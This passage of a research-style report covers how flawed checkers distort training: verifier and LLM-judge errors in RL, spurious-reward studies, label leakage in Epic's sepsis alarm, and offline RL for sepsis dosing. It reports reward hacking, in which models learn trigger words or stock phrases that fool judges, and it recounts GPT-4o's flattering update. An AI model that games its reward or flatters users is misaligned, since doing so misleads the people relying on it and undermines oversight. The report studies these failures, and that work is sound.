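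Tests can also reject good programs, for instance by requiring a detail that the task description doesn't include. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, and found flawed tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the set would be flawed. The set's tests can also accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the problems sampled, a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is meant for evaluating models, not training them, but engineers train software agents on tasks with the same kind of checker.

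Where no program can compare answers, a second language model judges them. These judges tend to accept too many answers, and some are easy to fool. One approved a response consisting only of a colon. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers, Meta's Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

### The margin between right and wrong answers

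Two error rates describe a checker. The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-negative rate, b, is the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns a reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference between them is the margin:

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a margin of 1, and a coin toss has a margin of 0. If a checker accepts 60% of wrong answers and only 50% of right ones, J is −0.1. These are margins for three real checkers, worked out from error rates that Gupta and Joshi report:

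| Checker | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The third checker was tested on different material, so its margin is only loosely comparable.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of J decides whether training works at all, while its size decides only how long training takes. They describe a model by p, its probability of answering a question wrongly, and derive how p changes under GRPO:

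rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η (eta) is the size of the training steps and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so if J is above zero, p falls until the model is always right, however poor the checker. If J is zero, p stays where it is on average, and if J is negative, p rises until the model is always wrong. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, also appeared in the theory of label noise. Rad and colleagues estimate that a margin of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

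Their mathematical analysis implies that a checker that rejects some right answers slows training more towards the end. When a model is nearly always right and the checker never rejects a right answer, a rare mistake is the only answer in its group to score 0, and GRPO penalizes it heavily. If the checker also rejects some right answers, the mistake is one of several answers scoring 0 and is penalized less. Cutting the remaining errors to a hundredth therefore multiplies the training time by about ten in the first case and a hundred in the second.

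Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems by adding random errors to the verdicts used to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But errors that slow learning still lead to a worse result when the training budget is fixed. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts and 14.6 to 16.0 at a margin of 0.3, with the lower score when most of the errors were false positives.

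### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, arithmetic can remove their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, then J is 0.6. An accepted answer earns (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.1)/0.6 = −0.17. The checker accepts 70% of right answers, so a right answer earns on average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer earns on average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. A perfect checker would give the same averages.

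Any single reward is still unreliable, and more so when J is small. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. It takes many answers for these to average close to 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which undoes any correction that only shifts and rescales them. If two of the eight answers in a group are accepted, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected rewards directly into the update, bypassing GRPO's normalization.

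They also propose a version that needs only b and never divides by J. An accepted answer gets a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of b − 1, here 0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 for wrong ones, so training penalizes wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes right ones. To estimate b during training, the program has a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

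Cai and colleagues report results close to those of training on error-free verdicts when the checker's errors are artificial. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Both corrections assume that the checker's errors don't depend on the answer's content, which is often false for real checkers.

### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and that 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. At the start of training, a is 0.01 and J could be 0.99, which looks excellent. But including the word guarantees a reward that an answer could otherwise earn only by being right, so training makes the word more common until nearly every answer contains it. By then a is close to 1, J is close to 0 and every answer in a group earns the same reward, leaving the model nothing more to learn from.

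In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built checkers with flaws of this kind. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct answers to these sums, so they could track the models' real accuracy alongside the checker's verdicts.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model stopped using that format and kept improving. In another run, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, and the model learned to reply in Chinese. False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, the value of *a* rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps, and accuracy levelled off below what the model reached when trained without checker errors.

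Two checkers with almost the same flaw had very different effects. One accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and the other accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy was 85.6% after clean training, 64.3% after training with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% after training with the "python" checker. With the "Certainly" checker, the model put the word at the start of its answer and then usually did the sum properly. With the "python" checker, the reward reinforced a habit that interfered with the arithmetic, because the model wrote a program it couldn't run and then made up a number.

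A third keyword, which earned the reward only half the time, did no such damage, because doing the sum earned more. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training began. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that made fewer errors but only plateaued with one that made more.

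Such flaws can arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a judge that could be fooled by stock openings, until 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". Against another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining that judge on the tricks already found prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at intervals during training. When they used it every tenth step, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

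This is why a margin measured before training is a poor guide to how well a judge will work during training. If the errors of the judge in the table were random, its margin of 0.50 would only mean that training needs more steps than with the matching program. But if the model can learn what the judge scores highly, that margin may shrink.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, even though J is zero for random rewards and the model should have learned nothing. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. The paper's first version also reported a gain of 24.1 points from using an answer key that contained only wrong answers, and 13.8 points from rewarding only the format. The same rewards often did nothing for models from other families,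 such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops a single update from changing a token's probability too much. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never hit the upper limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1, but it can hit the lower one. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often, and clipping cuts off only some of the downward pushes, so tokens that the model already favours become even more likely. This model already tended to reason by writing program code without running it. The share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers happened to be correct more often.

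Others suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a newer benchmark that can't have been in the Qwen model's training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

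In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept neither explanation as complete. They found gains in models outside the Qwen family. According to Gupta and Joshi, their position is that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that the strength of the model matters more. The reported starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt.

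The most recent study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained an early version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem preceded the random tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics or which answers are right. It must have had the ability already, and training made it use that ability more often, though how is still disputed. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a checker works, unless the developer also tries random rewards and gets a smaller rise.

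### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the answer key that Shao and colleagues had made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes for the wrong-answer experiment. They looked at 20 of the answers and found that eight were right, either because the problem had more than one valid answer or because the matching program had missed an equivalent form. They then checked the whole set with stronger models and by hand, and removed 16.4% of it.

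After training on the 12,769 remaining problems, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after clean training. It also scored 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. When half the answers in the key were wrong, five improved training methods all stayed at least 3 points behind clean training, including Cai and colleagues' second correction, even though it was given the true error rates.

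Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. In a sample of 600 database queries from BIRD, a widely used collection, they found and corrected errors in 62%. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original sample than when trained on the corrected one.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and they reversed every verdict in a random share of these groups. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within 1 point of training without reversals, and at 30% it stayed within about 2. At 40% it dropped substantially. They caution that the true losses could be larger, because they tested on only 90 problems and did only a few runs per setting.

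| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Coin-toss rewards | 21.4 points above the untrained model (clean: 29.1) |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Key made entirely of the model's own mistakes | 9.0 points below clean training |
| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | Human errors in 62% of the key | 5.7 to 12.1 points below clean training |
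| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 20% of groups reversed at random | Within 1 point of clean training |
| Egashira and colleagues | Two small models, arithmetic | Rewards for a keyword | From a plateau to near-total collapse |

The two papers disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Shao and colleagues measured how much a model improved from its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of a model trained on clean data. By the second measure, training on the original wrong-answer key left a shortfall of 5.0 points (29.1 − 24.1), and removing the right answers from that key increased the shortfall to 9.0. The papers' results differ by about four points on MATH-500, and some of that difference may come from variation between training runs.

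The kind of error explains most of the remaining difference between these results. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem graded wrongly on one pass was usually graded correctly on the next. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang's key was worse still because it consisted of mistakes the model already tended to make. The model earned far more reward from it than from a correct key, so training did little to push it toward other answers.

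Reversing whole groups is also an unusually mild form of noise. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, reversing every verdict makes all eight pass, and GRPO gets no training signal either way. If only one verdict is reversed, a wrong answer becomes the only one of the eight marked correct and gets an advantage of +2.65. At a reversal rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they reversed verdicts individually, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without errors. The score for individual reversals comes from only two runs.

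Even random errors harm some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, no right answer could match the cleaned key but some wrong ones did, so J was below zero and the theory predicts that accuracy will fall. The trained model nevertheless solved more problems than the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, and fewer only when each had several.

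In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find a checker's error and trigger it repeatedly matters more than how often the checker makes that error. The experiments support this, but the evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. None of the surveyed studies examined training on long agent tasks with a faulty checker.

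### Users as the checker

People can also be the checkers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model flattering. The updated model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply, and OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. In the terms used above, a thumbs-up for a pleasing but bad answer is a false positive, and agreeableness is a trigger that a model can produce in reply to almost anything. The ratings probably contributed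 to the flattery, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much they contributed.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like it, as one would expect if the ratings and the comparison shared a bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no release check specifically for flattery, and it released the model based on the test and comparison results.

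## Sepsis alarms: labels that record what doctors did

Unlike the users who rated ChatGPT's replies, doctors give feedback to a sepsis alarm without meaning to. The alarm's developers take its labels from hospital records, and the doctors' own orders make up much of those records.

In sepsis, the body reacts so severely to an infection that it damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors often can't tell whether a patient is developing sepsis, so an early warning would be valuable.

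Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version works much like the spam filter described earlier, but uses entries from the patient's record instead of words. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 20 minutes. Epic suggests setting the alarm threshold between 5 and 8.

### Learning from the doctors' suspicions

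The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two defects in the labels Epic used to train its sepsis model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time when clinicians responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, said that Epic had in effect trained it to find the cases clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed them. Epic presumably counted patients as healthy if nobody recognised their sepsis.

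Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics at 2 p.m. The antibiotics raise the model's score, which sets off the alarm at 2:20, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3 p.m. A test that compares the alarm with the formal definition counts this as a correct warning 40 minutes in advance, although the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

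The first independent test came from Michigan's own hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied a definition based on those of two federal health agencies to 38,455 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alarm threshold at 6, the results were:

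| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The sensitivity is 33% (843 of 2,552), so two-thirds of the cases would still have gone without an alert.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. A study at another hospital, cited by Dutta and colleagues, identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Its labels resembled Epic's training labels, so the study could easily fail to reveal problems with Epic's labels.

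### Counting only the early warnings

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of poor circulation) before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers scored the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off time.

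| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order, too | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model did slightly worse than guessing. But its apparent skill may not have come entirely from the doctors, because early in a stay the record contains little information for any model to use. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and that of the comparison model by 0.09, so a rough estimate of the extra loss from relying on doctors' orders is 0.06.

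The figure may have fallen below 0.5 because the scoring method used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours, which allows about 15 scores. A patient who stayed four days without sepsis or any relevant order would have had nearly 300 scores, and therefore many more chances of a high one.

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the data the model relied on reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefits patients, according to Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One such study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues think that result may be seriously biased.

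### Different hospitals, different years

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, compares the model's performance at nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for individual hospitals for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and reached 0.72 at two hospitals where the rate was below 5%.

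Patel and colleagues, at the hospital group Northwell Health, searched for studies published up to August 2025 and found 22 that tested Epic's prediction tools at other institutions. Only three covered the sepsis model, and its combined AUROC across them was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Two of the three come from the same Michigan hospital and overlap in time, so the evidence is less varied than the total of 922,754 patients suggests. An Epic spokesperson objected in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the reviewed studies had tested first-generation models.

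An alarm's behaviour can also change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In April 2020, Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

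Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients. The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were correct. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to them assume a bacterial infection.

### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum, and hospitals train it on their own records. Its labels are based on Sepsis-3, a published medical definition, instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

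Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold at each one so that the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
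| Median warning before clinicians acted, when correct | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

Excluding the scores that came after a doctor's order now makes little difference, so version 2 seems to have largely fixed the original's worst defect. Version 2 also did better than version 1 in all four systems. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on these patients, so the gain is smaller than a comparison with the old figure of 0.63 would suggest.

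One reason is that the new test included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Half of the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. Most of these visitors clearly don't have sepsis, and including them raises any model's AUROC. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department.

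They report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, but here too their results are less reassuring than their summary. The claim holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This fall is hard to interpret because a second measure, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved at the same time, so the stricter cut-off may have changed which patients the test included.

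Both studies use labels that depend on what clinicians did. A patient counts as having Sepsis-3 only if clinicians took a culture of blood or another body fluid, gave antibiotics and recorded signs of organ damage. If they never suspected an infection, the patient counts as free of sepsis, and an alarm that correctly flagged the case counts as false. Lenders have the same selective labels problem with rejected applicants.

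The recorded onset can also be too late. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed descriptions of eight real cases to 153 clinicians. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model can therefore give several hours' warning of the label and still be late by the standards of these clinicians. (They knew that they were taking part in a study of sepsis, which may have made them quicker to suspect it.)

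The choice of definition alone changes both the number of sepsis cases and the measured accuracy. Using the same scores from the same patients, Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3. With the definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality, they found 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. A third definition, designed for public health statistics, gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

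### Alarm fatigue

Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones too, which is known as alarm fatigue. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of about 60% would be a reasonable compromise. Version 2's positive predictive value is far lower. Of every 1,000 encounters in the four health systems, about 33 involved sepsis, and an alarm with 60% sensitivity would catch 20 of them. For 60% of its alerts to be correct, it could raise only 13 false alarms among the other 967 encounters, which requires a specificity of 98.6%. Version 2's measured specificities ranged from 83% to 96%.

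These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient may stay above the threshold for hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every high score as a separate alert and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can reduce the interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, but this doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

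False alarms can also harm patients directly, for example if doctors respond with antibiotics that a patient doesn't need. Raising the threshold would prevent some false alarms, but the right threshold varies widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed a threshold of 37.

### Do alarms help patients?

Other sepsis alarms have done better than Epic's first version. One is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's health system developed for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites, so the model also worked well outside Duke's hospitals. Its precision, averaged over all possible thresholds, was only 0.18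 to 0.25, which means that false alarms would still be common. The test used records from 2020 and 2021, so it could not measure whether alerts change treatment.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University followed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) in five hospitals for two years. They looked at patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

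That is encouraging, but the researchers did not decide at random which alerts got a prompt response. Clinicians may respond fastest when the signs of sepsis are clear or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve a patient's chances. The study also compared faster and slower responses to alerts, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS.

A five-hospital study reported by TechTarget compared Epic's model with three simpler, standard checklists based on measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. At higher thresholds, Epic's model balanced missed cases and false alarms better, but it warned later and missed more cases.

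*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of various alerts and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. Better detection can produce part of such a difference without saving anyone. Suppose that 14 of 100 recorded sepsis patients die. If a new alarm leads doctors to diagnose 20 more patients with mild sepsis who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 14% to 11.7%, a reduction of 17%, although the same 14 people die. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to the study that found 44% lower odds of death.

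A children's hospital system had more modest results with a commercial sepsis model, which was less accurate in use than its vendor had reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model (2025)* reports that the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result. Children with sepsis also received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. There were 45 deaths among 741 sepsis cases before the hospitals began using the model and 52 among 1,114 afterward. The alarm may have saved lives, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

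### How a working alarm spoils its labels

A sepsis alarm's accuracy is harder to measure when the alarm helps patients. If doctors respond to an alert and treat the infection before it damages any organs, the hospital never records sepsis, and the correct alert looks false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses this effect.

The alarm program in the introduction flagged 135 of 1,000 patients and caught 40 of the 50 who had the disease. If its warnings had come early enough for treatment to prevent half of those 40 cases, the records would show 30 cases, 20 of them with an alert. The alarm's sensitivity would appear to have fallen from 80% to 67%, and its positive predictive value from 30% to 15%. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, both figures would be zero, and the hospital might switch off the alarm even though its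 warnings had led to that treatment.

Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating C, the change in the share of patients with recorded disease that the alarm has caused. Here C is −20/1,000, or −0.02. Then

true positive predictive value = observed value − C / (share of patients flagged)

true sensitivity = 1 − (share of patients with disease but no alert) / (share with recorded disease − C)

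The first formula gives 0.148 + 0.02/0.135 = 0.30, and the second gives 1 − 0.01/(0.03 + 0.02) = 0.80, which are the original values. To estimate C, the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it because of the alarm. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 50 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 6% to 10%, C is −0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = −0.02.

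In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the uncorrected positive predictive value was off by as much as 65%. The method's weak point in practice is estimating the effect of treatment. Doctors give antibiotics to the patients who worry them most, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a helpful drug look harmful. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes dozens.

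A more direct check is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and see what happens to them. This gives unbiased labels, but once doctors rely on an alarm, withholding it may put those patients at risk. A hospital can avoid that risk by running a model silently before introducing it, as Mass General Brigham did, but a silent trial can't detect changes that come later.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient can then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the false alarm is recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived. However, the sites had already been using version 1, and prevented cases could have offset the extra diagnoses.

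Retraining would carry these errors into the next model. In the example, half of the patients whom the alarm correctly flagged have records that don't show the disease. A model trained on those records will underestimate the risk of similar patients, and some of them may not get an alert that would have led to treatment. A hospital that trains version 2 on its own records needs to know which alarms were running when doctors created those records, and what the doctors did in response.

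## Sepsis treatment: learning doses from deaths and survivals in old records

Sepsis widens the blood vessels, which leaves many patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which fill the vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow them. They revise the doses many times a day, and each choice affects what the patient will need next. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that doctors' decisions in these cases vary widely.

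Sepsis treatment seems suited to reinforcement learning because it is a series of decisions with a result at the end. No hospital would let a program try random doses on patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the program on records of what doctors did and what happened to the patients. If the only reward is survival or death, each patient provides one late result for dozens of decisions. The harder problem has turned out to be that the records show only what followed the doses doctors chose.

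### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018 and trained on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) explain how it works in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The program divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigns each step to one of 750 states, according to the patient's measurements and other illnesses. It sorts fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 possible actions. The program receives a reward of +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died. Where the 90-day result is missing, it uses survival in hospital.

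The program first counts how often each action in each state led to each other state four hours later, then uses these counts to find the action with the highest average value. Suppose in one state a low dose leads to a state worth 60 in 70% of cases and otherwise to one worth −20. The low dose is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. If a high dose leads to each of those two states half the time, it is worth 20, so the program picks the low dose. It does this for all 750 states, recalculates what each state is worth under the new choices, and repeats until the choices stop changing. The method is sound only if patients in the same state are alike whatever dose they received.

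Leaving discounting aside, the average reward depends only on the death rate. If 40% of patients die, it is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and if 30% die it is 40. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model, and the best policy's estimated value was much higher than that of the doctors' decisions in any version. They also tested the policy on a second set of records, from the medical-device company Philips. But no patient in the study received a dose on the program's advice, so the study did not show that the program improves care.

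### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

In one form of off-policy evaluation, researchers estimate how a new policy would have performed by giving extra weight to patients who happened to receive the treatment it recommends. Suppose 100 patients were in the same state and doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of them, of whom 15 survived. To evaluate a policy of treating everybody, the researchers ignore the 80 untreated patients and count each of the 20 treated ones five times, so that they represent all 100, and estimate survival at 75%.

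When treatment takes many steps, the weights multiply:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here b(a|s) is the probability that doctors take action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes it. If the policy always recommends one action in each state, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the doctors take a different action. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour steps, and few records match a policy at all of them.

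| Chance that doctors choose the policy's action at each step | Records that match at all 18 steps | Matching records among 3,855 patients | Weight of each matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 in a million | 0.01 | 262,144 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 69 | 56 |
| 90% | 15% | 579 | 7 |
| 96% | 48% | 1,849 | 2 |

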